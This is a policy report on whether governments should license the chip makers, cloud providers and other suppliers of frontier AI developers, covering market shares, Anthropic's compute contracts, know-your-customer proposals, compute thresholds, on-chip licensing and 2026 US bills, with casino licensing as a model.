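# Licensing the Suppliers of Frontier AI Developers: Chip Makers, Cloud Providers and Other Vendors

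## What frontier AI developers buy, from whom, and why suppliers might be licensed

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the best known. The work takes enormous computing power, or compute. A data centre for it holds tens of thousands of specialised chips, which the developer needs both to train a model and to run it for customers for as long as it is on sale. Several of the leading developers own few of these chips and depend on suppliers, which are separate firms that sell a developer something it needs to train or run models. They depend most on cloud providers, which rent out computing power in their own data centres. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses the wider term "compute provider" because it also covers companies such as Meta that run large data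 centres mainly for themselves.

Proposals to regulate frontier AI usually target developers. Licensing suppliers would extend regulation to the firms that developers cannot train models without. Whether that makes sense depends on who those firms are, how many compete at each step of the supply chain, and what harm a regulator expects from them.

### The supply chain, step by step

The supply chain starts in the Netherlands with ASML, the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. These machines print the finest layers of circuitry onto silicon wafers, and the factories that make Nvidia's and Google's AI chips depend on them.

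ASML's customers include foundries, which are factories that make chips to other companies' designs. The largest by far is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). It held 75% of the foundry market in the third quarter of 2026, up from 72% a year earlier, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint that Lahiri relays in *What Is Going on With Taiwan Semiconductor Stock on Friday?* Samsung had about 6.4% and China's SMIC about 5%. TrendForce, another research firm, put TSMC's share at 72.5% in the second quarter, as Focus Taiwan reported in *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, expects 44% for the year, because IDC counts a much wider market that includes firms making non-memory chips of their own. A law that required licenses for suppliers above some market share would therefore have to define the market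 first. All of these figures also cover chips for phones and cars, and TSMC's share of advanced AI chips alone is probably higher.

High-bandwidth memory consists of stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Three companies make nearly all of it. SamMobile (2026) reported second-quarter shares of 50% for SK hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for Micron. Samsung had 15% a year earlier, so the ranking can change quickly while the number of sellers stays the same. The wider market for DRAM, the type of memory used in those stacks, has a growing fourth seller. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* shows the Chinese maker CXMT rising from 4% to 10% within a year.

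The companies that design AI chips mostly own no leading-edge factories. Nvidia and AMD design processors and send the designs to TSMC to be made. Google designs its own chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), with help from Broadcom, and Amazon designs one called Trainium. Nvidia dominates chip design, though Google now largely supplies itself. The research group Epoch AI estimates, in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), that Google owns computing capacity equal to about 5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world's total, and that TPUs account for almost 4 million of that. On those numbers, TPUs owned by Google make up about a fifth of all AI compute. According to Epoch AI, citing Nvidia's disclosures, four or five customers brought in about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026.

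Server assemblers such as Foxconn, Dell and Supermicro then mount the chips on boards, add networking and cooling, and ship finished racks. A buyer can switch assemblers far more easily than foundries. Assembly matters to a regulator mostly because a chip designer often delivers to the assembler rather than to the company that will run the chips, so the designer's sales records may not identify that company.

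Cloud providers are the last link in the supply chain before the developer. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together took 67% of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*. That figure covers all cloud computing, not just AI. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned a little over 5%, not counting smuggled chips and capacity they rent abroad. New companies do enter the market. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, grew from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion in quarterly revenue in two years, according to TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*.

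### Who supplies OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

In early 2026, OpenAI rented computing power mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, which makes it a very large customer but not an overwhelming one.

Anthropic's suppliers are easier to list, because the company filed a prospectus for an initial public offering in October 2026. The table gives its largest commitments, as reported in *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (Hindustan Times). The last row comes from a Wall Street Journal story on a draft of the prospectus, quoted in thezvi's newsletter post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

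| Supplier | What Anthropic has agreed to buy | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Equipment leases | $161.2 billion |
| SpaceXAI | Computing power | up to $120.5 billion |
| Google | Cloud computing through 2033 | at least $114.5 billion |
| Amazon | Cloud computing through 2036 | at least $110 billion |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing | at least $44.9 billion |
| Nscale and Lambda | Rented Nvidia chips, through 2033 and 2034 | up to $86 billion |

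Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft the agreed sums whether or not it uses the capacity. With further orders, the total is about $800 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* in Tom's Hardware.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took a different route. Until SpaceX bought it, it was the only large independent developer that owned most of the compute it used, although outside investors co-owned some of its data centres. SpaceXAI, the AI business of the combined company, now appears in the table as a seller to one of its own competitors.

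Google is also both a developer and a supplier, on a larger scale. It divides its quarter of the world's AI compute between Google DeepMind, its other products and outside cloud customers, including Anthropic. OpenAI may be heading the same way, since TechInsights lists it among the fastest-growing second-tier cloud providers. A licence for suppliers would therefore cover several developers as well, and a lawmaker who wanted to treat the two groups differently would have to apply different rules to different parts of the same company.

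### Four instruments, and which of them exist

An entity licence permits a firm to operate in a line of business. The regulator examines the firm itself and can refuse the licence or later withdraw it. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, sketches a version for AI. Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres where OpenAI trains its models, and OpenAI would need one licence to train there and another to release the resulting models. Because Smith ties the supplier's licence to the data centre, a regulator would start with the site's security and might never examine Microsoft's shareholders or directors, whom it would examine first under a full entity licence.

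The best general argument for examining companies comes from a paper about developers, Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). The paper objects to rules that apply only to models above a set amount of training compute, because the technology changes faster than the rules. Its example is o1-mini, a small OpenAI model that outperformed many larger ones at mathematics and coding but would almost certainly have fallen outside a 2024 California bill aimed at frontier models. The paper proposes that the law cover large companies instead, identified for instance by their annual spending on AI research. This reasoning partly applies to suppliers, since chips and cloud services also change every year while the same firms keep selling them. But it only supports regulating those firms, which a state can do without requiring a license.

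A transaction licence covers one sale or shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, uses these licences for exports of advanced AI chips. If BIS refuses one, the seller cannot export those chips but can stay in business.

Registration is less demanding than licensing and differs from it in that officials cannot refuse an unsuitable company. A firm tells the state that it exists and what it does, and an official can send the form back if it is incomplete. Writers on AI policy sometimes conflate the two. Smith, for example, describes licensing as a system in which developers and the firms that support them "register with a government body" and then follow set practices.

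Finally, a legislature can place duties on every firm of a certain kind without requiring any of them to apply for approval first. Heim and colleagues point out that cloud providers already have duties to report child sexual abuse material, protect personal data and, in some places, restrict terrorist content. A firm that breaks such a duty faces penalties afterwards.

Two of the four exist today for the firms that supply frontier AI. Exports of advanced chips require transaction licences, and cloud providers have general duties that legislators wrote to address other problems. No government appears to require an entity licence for supplying a frontier AI developer. No government appears to keep a register of such suppliers either, though some are on general business or cybersecurity registers. In 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to make cloud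 providers identify foreign customers and report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

An episode at Nvidia in November 2026 gives some idea of what happens without an entity licence. The board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive after he had resigned over an alleged relationship with a woman whom American intelligence agencies suspect of spying for China. In a statement published in Mint's *Nvidia brings back Jensen Huang as CEO amid China 'spy' affair row*, the company said its board had received input from senior levels of the US government and was confident that his return posed no national security risk. President Trump took credit for the decision, according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, while several congressional investigations remained open. The board reached its view in private conversations with politicians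 who wanted Huang back. Under an entity licence, a regulator would have had to decide the question in a suitability finding, which is a formal decision on whether a person or firm is fit to take part in the industry, using criteria known in advance.

### What a regulator might fear from a supplier, and how to test for it

**Theft and sabotage.** A cloud provider has physical custody of its customers' most valuable property, the weights of their models. The weights are a very large file of numbers, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Smith raises the possibility that a competing country could steal a frontier system trained on a poorly secured computing cluster, and Heim and colleagues treat security as one of a compute provider's main jobs. Sabotage could also begin earlier in the supply chain, if someone altered a chip or a software update.

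These fears call for a security test, in which an examiner would ask who can reach the machines, how the firm screens those people, and whether a foreign government can give the firm orders. The firm's profits would hardly matter. The test would apply less to ASML and TSMC, which never hold a customer's model and so cannot leak one, though tampering at a foundry is conceivable. Cloud providers already have strong commercial reasons to guard customers' data, which weakens the case for a full licence wherever a binding security standard and regular inspection would achieve the same result.

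**Improper influence.** A supplier with secure data centres can still have too much influence over its customer. In its prospectus, Anthropic calls the big cloud companies "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic warns that these companies can see its pricing and might favour their own models, and that moving its work to other providers would be slow and expensive. Contracts may give suppliers more influence than votes, since the strategic partners that own Anthropic shares hold mainly a non-voting class, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). SpaceX's prospectus describes a computing deal with Anthropic worth $1.25 billion a month that either side can cancel on ninety days' notice, as the newsletter capefearadvisors reports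 in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A rival could therefore withdraw a good deal of Anthropic's computing capacity in about three months.

To test whether a supplier has influence over a developer, a regulator would have to read their contracts, loan agreements and share registers, and repeat the review whenever they signed a new deal. Physical security at data centres would not help with this. Suppliers also depend on developers. A provider with a $110 billion order has a strong reason to keep the customer happy, and Anthropic buys from companies that compete with one another. A supplier's investment in a developer may warrant public disclosure, but it does not obviously make the supplier unfit.

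Some suppliers could do great harm just by ceasing to supply. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, but TSMC makes chips for all four. Anthropic has already reported that TSMC could not always meet demand. An earthquake, a blockade or a long power cut at TSMC's plants in Taiwan would affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at the same time. Developers also share cloud providers, though the overlap is less severe. CoreWeave, for example, rents computing power to OpenAI and Meta and has a deal with Anthropic. If a cloud provider failed, some of the world's other AI compute could in principle take over the work, because frontier developers as a group probably use less than half of the total.

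A licence meant to prevent supply interruptions would test the firm's solvency, spare capacity and recovery plans, and how quickly its customers could switch to another supplier. TSMC could fail this test even with blameless directors and excellent security. An entity licence is least suited to this aim, because the regulator's final sanction is to withdraw it, and withdrawing TSMC's licence would cause the stoppage it was meant to prevent. TSMC's $265 billion commitment to chip-making in the United States probably reduces the danger more than a licence could.

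A regulator may also want to license suppliers because they can help control developers. Heim and colleagues note that governments rely heavily on what AI companies report about themselves. They compare a cloud provider to an airline, which must check passengers' identities and refuse boarding to some of them. A provider could likewise keep records of who uses how much compute, verify what customers tell the authorities, and cut off those who break the rules. From billing records and basic data about its hardware, a provider can probably tell a large training run from ordinary use and estimate its size. Without access to the customer's code, it cannot see what data went into the model or whether the developer carried out a particular safety test.

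The case for licensing a supplier also depends on whether it would be a dependable gatekeeper, one that knows its customers, keeps accurate records, and obeys an order to cut off a customer that brings in billions. Concentration helps because a regulator would have to deal with only a handful of large firms, though it is also why the failure of any one of them would be so dangerous. But a developer refused by one provider can try another, so the scheme works only if all the large providers take part, and Heim and colleagues accept that other countries would also need to join. They argue for legal obligations on providers, which a legislature could impose without licensing anyone. A licence would add the threat of closure, but no government seems likely to close Amazon's cloud business over a lapse in record-keeping.

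Gatekeeping is weakest where the gatekeeper and the developer belong to the same company. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover internal use, so that an AI company cannot avoid them by claiming it is not a customer. Even so, Google would be reporting on Google DeepMind, and SpaceXAI on itself. Amazon would have to be willing to cut off service to Anthropic, in which it has invested about $18 billion.

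## Proposals to license or police sellers of computing power

Most proposals for regulating sellers of compute would let them operate without a licence, but would penalise them if they failed to identify their customers and report some of them to the government. A few proposals would go further and require a company to get a licence from a regulator before running a large data centre.

### ControlAI's compute licence

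The clearest proposal for a licence comes from ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit AI systems more intelligent than people. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* has American, British and general versions, all of which propose three licences. A developer would need a training licence for any model trained with a total of more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations). A company that built applications on a licensed model would need an application licence. Cloud providers and data centres would need a compute licence if they operated at speeds above 10^17 FLOP per second.

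ControlAI's proposed compute licence would require holders to track their hardware and carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks to establish who each customer is and what the customer will do with the product. The aim is to stop people using large amounts of compute for unregulated AI development. The scheme does not cover the licensee's owners, directors or debts. It is an entity licence in form, but the regulator would examine the firm's procedures and make no suitability finding about the people who run it.

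The American version would move the government's AI safety institute out of the Commerce Department and make it the regulator, as an independent agency. The President would nominate its commissioners and the Senate would confirm them, with seats split almost evenly between the parties. Fees from the regulated companies could fund the agency. In ControlAI's British version, the regulator would be the UK's AI Security Institute, under the science ministry. In every version, a board of experts would set the thresholds and could order a model or application shut down.

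The proposal is least detailed about penalties. The general version includes loss of licences, deletion of AI systems and criminal prosecution, but ControlAI applies these to developers who break its bans on dangerous capabilities. It names no penalty for a data centre that loses track of its chips or skips a customer check. A regulator might close a small operator for such a breach, but the scheme would need fines or some other lesser sanction for the largest clouds.

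### Making providers check their customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government adapt know-your-customer rules from banking, which require banks to verify who their clients are and report suspicious activity. Companies that rent out compute would have to verify the identity of any customer renting more than a set amount and report high-risk customers to the government. The government would revise the threshold as the technology changed, so that the rules would not affect ordinary customers. Egan and Heim argue that this would be more precise than controlling chip sales, because a provider can limit how much compute a customer rents and end the rental at any time, while a government cannot easily get a chip back once it has left the country.

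They accept that the scheme would miss some risks and would need similar rules abroad and officials who understand the technology. The duty can also fail, as it has in banking. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to violating American anti-money-laundering law and agreed to pay about $3 billion, after criminals had moved hundreds of millions of dollars through its accounts over several years. Banks have had supervisors and compliance departments for decades, while cloud providers would start without the same habits or inspectors.

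Heim and colleagues go further, proposing that the provider act as a gatekeeper and intermediary between the state and the developer. The provider would still never have to judge whether a model was safe. This is sensible, since a company that rents out servers has no special competence in AI safety, but it means the scheme can be no better than the underlying rules for developers.

The US government came closest to imposing such checks in January 2024, when the Commerce Department, through BIS, proposed a rule for American sellers of "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented processing, storage or networking on which customers run their own software. The rule would have applied to providers of any size, from a company with a few dozen servers to Amazon, and would have covered free trials. Each provider would have needed a written programme for establishing whether a customer was foreign.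 It would have had to collect foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details, contact details and internet addresses, and verify the identity of those customers and their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control them. Providers would also have had to hold their foreign resellers to the same standard and certify their programmes to Commerce every year.

Providers would also have had to report any foreign customer they learned was training a large AI model with potential for malicious hacking. Commerce could have barred or restricted accounts for particular foreign persons or countries. Breaches would have fallen under the emergency-powers law behind most American sanctions, which allows heavy fines and, for wilful violations, up to 20 years in prison.

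Commerce took comments until the end of April 2024 and appears never to have issued a final rule. The requirement to report training runs lost its legal basis when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. The identification duty rests on an older order, which Trump signed on the last full day of his first term, so his administration could still complete it. So far it has preferred export controls. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these, an interim rule of November 2026 on Chinese developers' use of overseas data centres. Even if completed, the 2024 rule would have done little to police frontier development, because its verification and reporting duties applied only to foreign customers, and OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies.

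California's SB 1047 would have covered American customers too. The California Legislature summarised the duty, in an early version of the bill, as one to have written policies for any customer that uses enough compute to train a model covered by the bill. The final text applied it to anyone operating a computing cluster, meaning machines joined by very fast networking with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. Before providing that much compute, the operator would have had to:

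- record the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model, which generally meant one needing more than 10^26 operations and costing over $100 million
- keep logs of access, and keep its records for seven years in case the state Attorney General asked for them
- be able to shut down promptly all the resources that the customer was using to train or run models

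The Attorney General could have sued an operator that broke these rules for up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a cap of $10 million for related violations. Even that cap is less than 0.01% of the $110 billion order Amazon received from Anthropic.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main objection was that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He did not single out the cluster duties, but SB 53, which California passed a year later, puts its safety duties on developers and does not require cluster operators to check their customers.

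### Who the thresholds would cover

California's threshold is a thousand times ControlAI's. Nvidia's H100 chip, the usual yardstick, performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for AI training. ControlAI's threshold of 10^17 operations per second is therefore equivalent to about 100 H100s, or about thirteen standard servers, and California's to about 100,000.

ControlAI does not specify the number format, which affects how many chips reach the threshold. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so the threshold would fall to 50 chips. On ordinary 32-bit arithmetic it performs only about 67 trillion operations per second, and the threshold rises to roughly 1,500 chips. US export rules avoid this problem by using total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each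 number. An H100 at 16 bits has a TPP of 989 × 16, or about 16,000, so the export threshold of 12 million TPP is about 750 H100s.

It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach either threshold. Each of Nvidia's Blackwell chips runs at about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits, so 40 are enough for ControlAI's threshold and about 300 for the export one. Nvidia sells them in racks of 72, so a single rack would require a compute licence under ControlAI's proposal.

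The table includes xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis as a frontier comparison. Colossus opened in 2024 with 100,000 H100s and had about 200,000 chips by early 2025, though the largest clusters of 2026 are bigger. The table counts all 200,000 as H100s, which slightly understates the cluster's computing power, and shows how long each amount of hardware would take to perform 10^25 operations, the threshold for ControlAI's training licence.

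| Threshold or cluster | Operations per second at 16 bits | Number of H100s | Time to reach 10^25 at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI compute licence | 10^17 | 100 | 3.2 years |
| US export threshold | 7.5 × 10^17 | 750 | 5 months |
| SB 1047 computing cluster | 10^20 | 100,000 | 28 hours |
| Colossus in early 2025 | 2 × 10^20 | 200,000 | 14 hours |

Real training runs achieve perhaps a third of a chip's theoretical speed. At that rate, an operator just above ControlAI's compute threshold would need almost ten years to train a model that required a training licence. Finishing in 90 days would take about 4,000 H100s. If the purpose is to find unlicensed training, regulators could set the compute threshold about forty times higher and miss very little. A low threshold makes more sense against other dangers, since a hundred chips are probably enough to run a copy of a stolen frontier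 model, and a determined group might spread its training over many small sites. ControlAI, however, justifies the licence by the need to control development.

The number of firms that would need a licence can only be estimated roughly, because no public list of operators exists. Epoch AI's figures imply a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The five largest owners hold 71% of that and would need a licence under any of these thresholds. Everyone else owns the remaining 6 million or so. If those other operators averaged 10,000 H100-equivalents each, there would be about 600 of them, and if they averaged 1,000, there would be about 6,000. ControlAI's licence would therefore probably cover between several hundred and several thousand organisations worldwide, most of which have nothing to do with frontier AI. For example, Princeton University bought 300 H100s for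 its researchers and the University of Texas at Austin set up a cluster of 600, both around the start of 2024. Each would have needed a compute licence, though each is below the export threshold. The California threshold would cover perhaps one or two dozen companies, nearly all of them frontier developers or their suppliers.

A threshold can apply to the seller's capacity or to the customer's use. ControlAI sets one for the capacity a seller operates but states no minimum for KYC checks, so a licensed provider might have to investigate a student who rented one chip for an afternoon. Egan and Heim base their threshold on how much computing power the customer uses. The two approaches would combine well, with a moderate threshold for licensing sellers and a much higher one for detailed checks on their customers.

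### What a provider can observe

A customer renting a frontier cluster reserves thousands of identical chips for months, usually in one place and with the fastest available networking, after long negotiations over price. The provider knows the customer's legal name, how it pays, which chips it has and for how many hours. From these records alone, the provider can calculate the most compute the customer could have used. Fifty thousand H100s running for 60 days could perform at most 2.6 × 10^26 operations. Even at a tenth of full speed, they would perform well over 10^25, so the provider could be sure, without looking at the customer's files, that the customer had enough compute to cross a threshold of 10^25.

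The provider can look at how the machines behave to tell whether the customer was training a model or running a finished one. In conventional training, thousands of chips exchange data constantly and draw a steady, high level of power for weeks. When a company serves a model to the public, the load rises and falls with the time of day, and small groups of chips work independently. This distinction has become less reliable because developers now do much of their training by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and is then adjusted according to which attempts succeeded. From the outside, generating these attempts looks much like serving customers.

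Contracts and privacy law prevent a cloud provider from seeing a customer's code, training data and test results, and increasingly the hardware does too. The H100 chip supports "confidential computing", which encrypts a customer's data so that the machine's owner cannot read it. A provider therefore cannot tell whether a customer's model can help design a pathogen.

A cloud provider also sees only its own share of a customer's work. Anthropic has agreed to rent compute from at least six companies. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres, so a single run need not stay in one building. If a developer divided a run between two providers, each might record an amount under the reporting threshold. Only someone with both sets of records could add them up, so a serious scheme would have to send every provider's reports to one office and set each provider's threshold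 well below the total it was meant to detect.

Resellers cause a different problem, because a provider may know its customer well and know nothing about the customer's customers. Lau and colleagues report allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and a major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China. Commerce put Megaspeed on the BIS Entity List of restricted foreign organisations in November 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Jensen Huang had told Bloomberg that Nvidia had counted every chip it shipped to Megaspeed, a claim that Senator Elizabeth Warren disputes. Even an accurate count would have shown only where the chips were, not whether people in another country were using them over the internet.

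### When the developer owns the data centre, or the provider owns part of the developer

Everything a provider can tell a regulator comes from a sale, with a contract, an invoice and a seller that wants to be paid for every hour. When Google DeepMind trains a model in Google's data centres, the company moves capacity between internal projects, which it can describe as it likes, so any report it filed on itself would have no invoices to support it.

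Records from further up the supply chain fill part of the gap. If a developer buys its chips from Nvidia, a regulator can compare Nvidia's deliveries with the developer's declared capacity. Google designs its own chips, so the regulator would have to ask Broadcom and TSMC how many they had helped produce. Their answers would show Google's total capacity but not how Google used it.

A cloud provider that invests in a developer still has billing records for that developer. Amazon bills Anthropic whether or not it owns Anthropic shares, and Amazon's staff would break the law if they hid a reportable training run. But reporting one could hurt Amazon financially, because a government order against Anthropic could reduce the value of Amazon's stake and delay models that Amazon sells through its own cloud service. Still, I would not put much weight on the shares alone.

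The $110 billion order would give Amazon much the same motive even if it owned no shares, so a ban on cross-investment would remove less of the conflict than it seems to. A provider that competes with its customer can have the opposite bias. A broad power to cut off suspect customers would give SpaceXAI a lawful excuse to harm Anthropic. Fixed numerical triggers would help in both cases because they leave the provider little to decide. A rule that only the regulator can order a cut-off would also help.

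### Licences enforced by the chip

Another proposal would build the licence into the hardware, so that enforcement would not need the provider's cooperation. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024) argues for the general approach, and *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design for Offline Licensing* (Petrie, 2024) gives a technical design. Each chip would run firmware, its built-in control software, that checks for a valid licence. The licence would be a small file with a digital signature that the chip could verify and only the regulator could produce. It might cover a set amount of use, after which the chip would stop working until its owner loaded a new file. The scheme is called "offline" licensing because the chip needs no internet connection, since the file can reach it by any route.

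The regulator could ration compute directly in this way. An H100 running at full speed takes about 2.8 million hours to perform 10^25 operations, so the holder of a licence for fewer chip-hours than that could not reach the training threshold with those chips. Unlike customer checks, this method works equally well on chips that a developer rents and chips that it owns.

Petrie argues that a firmware update could add a basic version to existing chips within about a year if they already have certain common security features, and that public documents suggest the H100 has them. Someone with the right equipment could probably defeat the check on one chip by physically tampering with it, though doing so reliably on thousands would be much harder. Owners of the millions of chips already in use would have to install the update, and Google would be writing the firmware that restricts its own use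 of chips. The signing key would be a major target for theft, since a thief could issue unlimited licences. A hostile or careless official could also switch off a country's data centres by withholding licences. Nvidia publicly objected to kill switches in chips in August 2025, arguing that they would give hackers a way in.

An on-chip licence shares the provider's main limitation. It controls how much computing someone does and reveals nothing about the resulting model.

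Checking where chips are located is a more modest measure and has more political support. The Chip Security Act would require location checks for exported advanced chips, and Lau and colleagues list it among the measures lawmakers hoped to add to the annual defence bill in late 2026. Nvidia has announced that some overseas cloud providers must verify where its chips are. A location check could show that a chip had left Singapore for China, but it would not stop the chip from working or identify a remote user.

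### What the 2026 bills in Congress ask of suppliers

Judging by the sponsors' summaries and press accounts, the main frontier AI bills of 2026 regulate developers and place no duties on chip makers or cloud providers.

The strictest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, describes a permanent ban on superintelligent systems and a pause on advanced development until a new federal agency has rules in place. The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Penalties include up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, and they also apply to anyone who tries to circumvent the bans. A cloud provider that knowingly hosted a forbidden training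 run might therefore be liable. But it would have no duty to find out what its customers were doing, so the agency would have to discover secret runs some other way.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating compute. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers, all directed at frontier developers. The discussion draft that followed would also let the Commerce Department's AI centre, CAISI, require developers to stay within limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models", as Hashim and colleagues report. Compute is the most measurable of those inputs. To enforce a compute limit, CAISI would want to know how much a developer had used, and the cloud providers hold those records. Requiring them to report it would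 be a small addition to the draft. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December 2026, would create a full licensing system for models that required government approval before release. Hashim and colleagues mention no equivalent for data centres. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Trahan has since published a revised version without Obernolte.

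FRONTIER would license one kind of supplier, the independent verification organisations that assess developers' safety work. Under the July version, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), a Commerce official would license these organisations, and every very large developer would have to hire one. The bill would license these auditors because the state would rely on their reports. The state would rely on cloud providers in the same way if it made them its gatekeepers, so the bill offers a precedent for licensing cloud providers too.

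The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill, uses cloud computing prices only to determine which systems it covers. It would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million to train at American cloud prices and earned at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Companies would have to be able to shut their systems down, and could pay up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. SB 1047 would have required cluster operators as well as developers to have a similar capability, which is useful if a developer cannot or will not shut down its own system.

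Two other bills would affect suppliers indirectly. A 2025 U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require a plan for Congress on overseeing advanced AI, including possible licensing requirements and continuous monitoring of AI hardware. Sanders's U.S. Senate bill of March 2026 would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed safeguards on AI. This would hurt suppliers more than any licence, regardless of how careful they were.

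Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act goes furthest towards licensing companies themselves, though it is still a framework without bill text. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Congress would have to approve the charter of any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and a new federal authority would approve charters for smaller ones. Charters would need renewal every ten years. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, and the framework would ban cross-shareholdings. When asked, Jayapal said Amazon Web Services would have to choose and sell one side, according to Saxena (2026), in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*.

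That separation would give every developer an outside supplier, restoring the sales records that disappear when one company does both jobs. It is unclear whether the supplier would need a charter, because the framework does not define "AI company". A broad definition could include Nvidia and CoreWeave, which would otherwise be unlicensed.

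## Background checks on suppliers and the people who run them

A law licensing chip makers or cloud providers would have to specify what the regulator examines. Casino law is the fullest working example. American states investigate casino suppliers and their owners and managers, then issue a suitability finding. A supplier that fails cannot sell its equipment to any casino in the state.

### Which suppliers and which people have to apply

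Nevada sorts the gambling industry into four tiers by how much influence a person or company has over gambling, according to *Obtaining a Non-Restricted Gaming License in Nevada*, a 2020 guide by the law firm Lewis Roca Rothgerber Christie. Casino employees register and go through a basic background check. Agents who bring high rollers to casinos file more information and pay a $2,000 fee. The third tier covers payment processors, identity-checking services and information technology firms, along with shops and bars that have up to 15 slot machines. Casinos and companies that make or distribute gambling equipment need a full licence.

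New Jersey sorts casino suppliers into three levels. Its Division of Gaming Enforcement examines makers of gambling equipment most closely and requires a lighter "ancillary" licence of firms such as payment processors for online gambling. Almost everyone else who sells to a casino, including laundries and builders, must at least register. A chip designer would probably belong at the top of either system, since it sells the specialised machines AI development runs on. ASML sells nothing to AI developers, so it might not have to apply.

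The key persons are the directors, executives and large shareholders who must pass the investigation along with the firm. For a publicly traded company, Nevada requires applications from the president and anyone who acts as chief executive, finance, operating, technical or information officer. The board's chair, its lead director, the head of its audit committee and any shareholder with more than 10% of a class of voting shares normally have to apply too. Pension funds and other institutional investors can ask for a waiver. In a private company, every officer and director needs a licence, as does every shareholder with more than 5%. Nevada can also summon lenders and landlords, though it seldom does.

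These rules would cover Larry Ellison, who owns about 40% of Oracle, and Google's founders, who hold most of a special class of voting shares. At Nvidia, the rules would cover Jensen Huang, as well as the finance chief and the board's chair, but not most of the other directors.

### What they file, who investigates and who decides

An individual applicant in Nevada first fills out a form of about 65 pages on family, education, marriages, lawsuits, arrests, jobs and finances. Investigators then ask for passports, a will, and five years of tax returns and bank statements. Lewis Roca Rothgerber Christie describes the inquiry's scope as "nearly unlimited". Agents can read personal emails and phones, interview former spouses and employers, and open sealed criminal records.

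Much of the work is tracing money. Agents follow large deposits back to their origin and check whether the applicant's income could have paid for what the applicant owns. They want to know whether the applicant is a front for someone who could never get a licence. Early on, they also go through the form with the applicant page by page, which gives the applicant a second chance to mention anything left out. If the agents later find a serious omission, that omission itself counts against the applicant.

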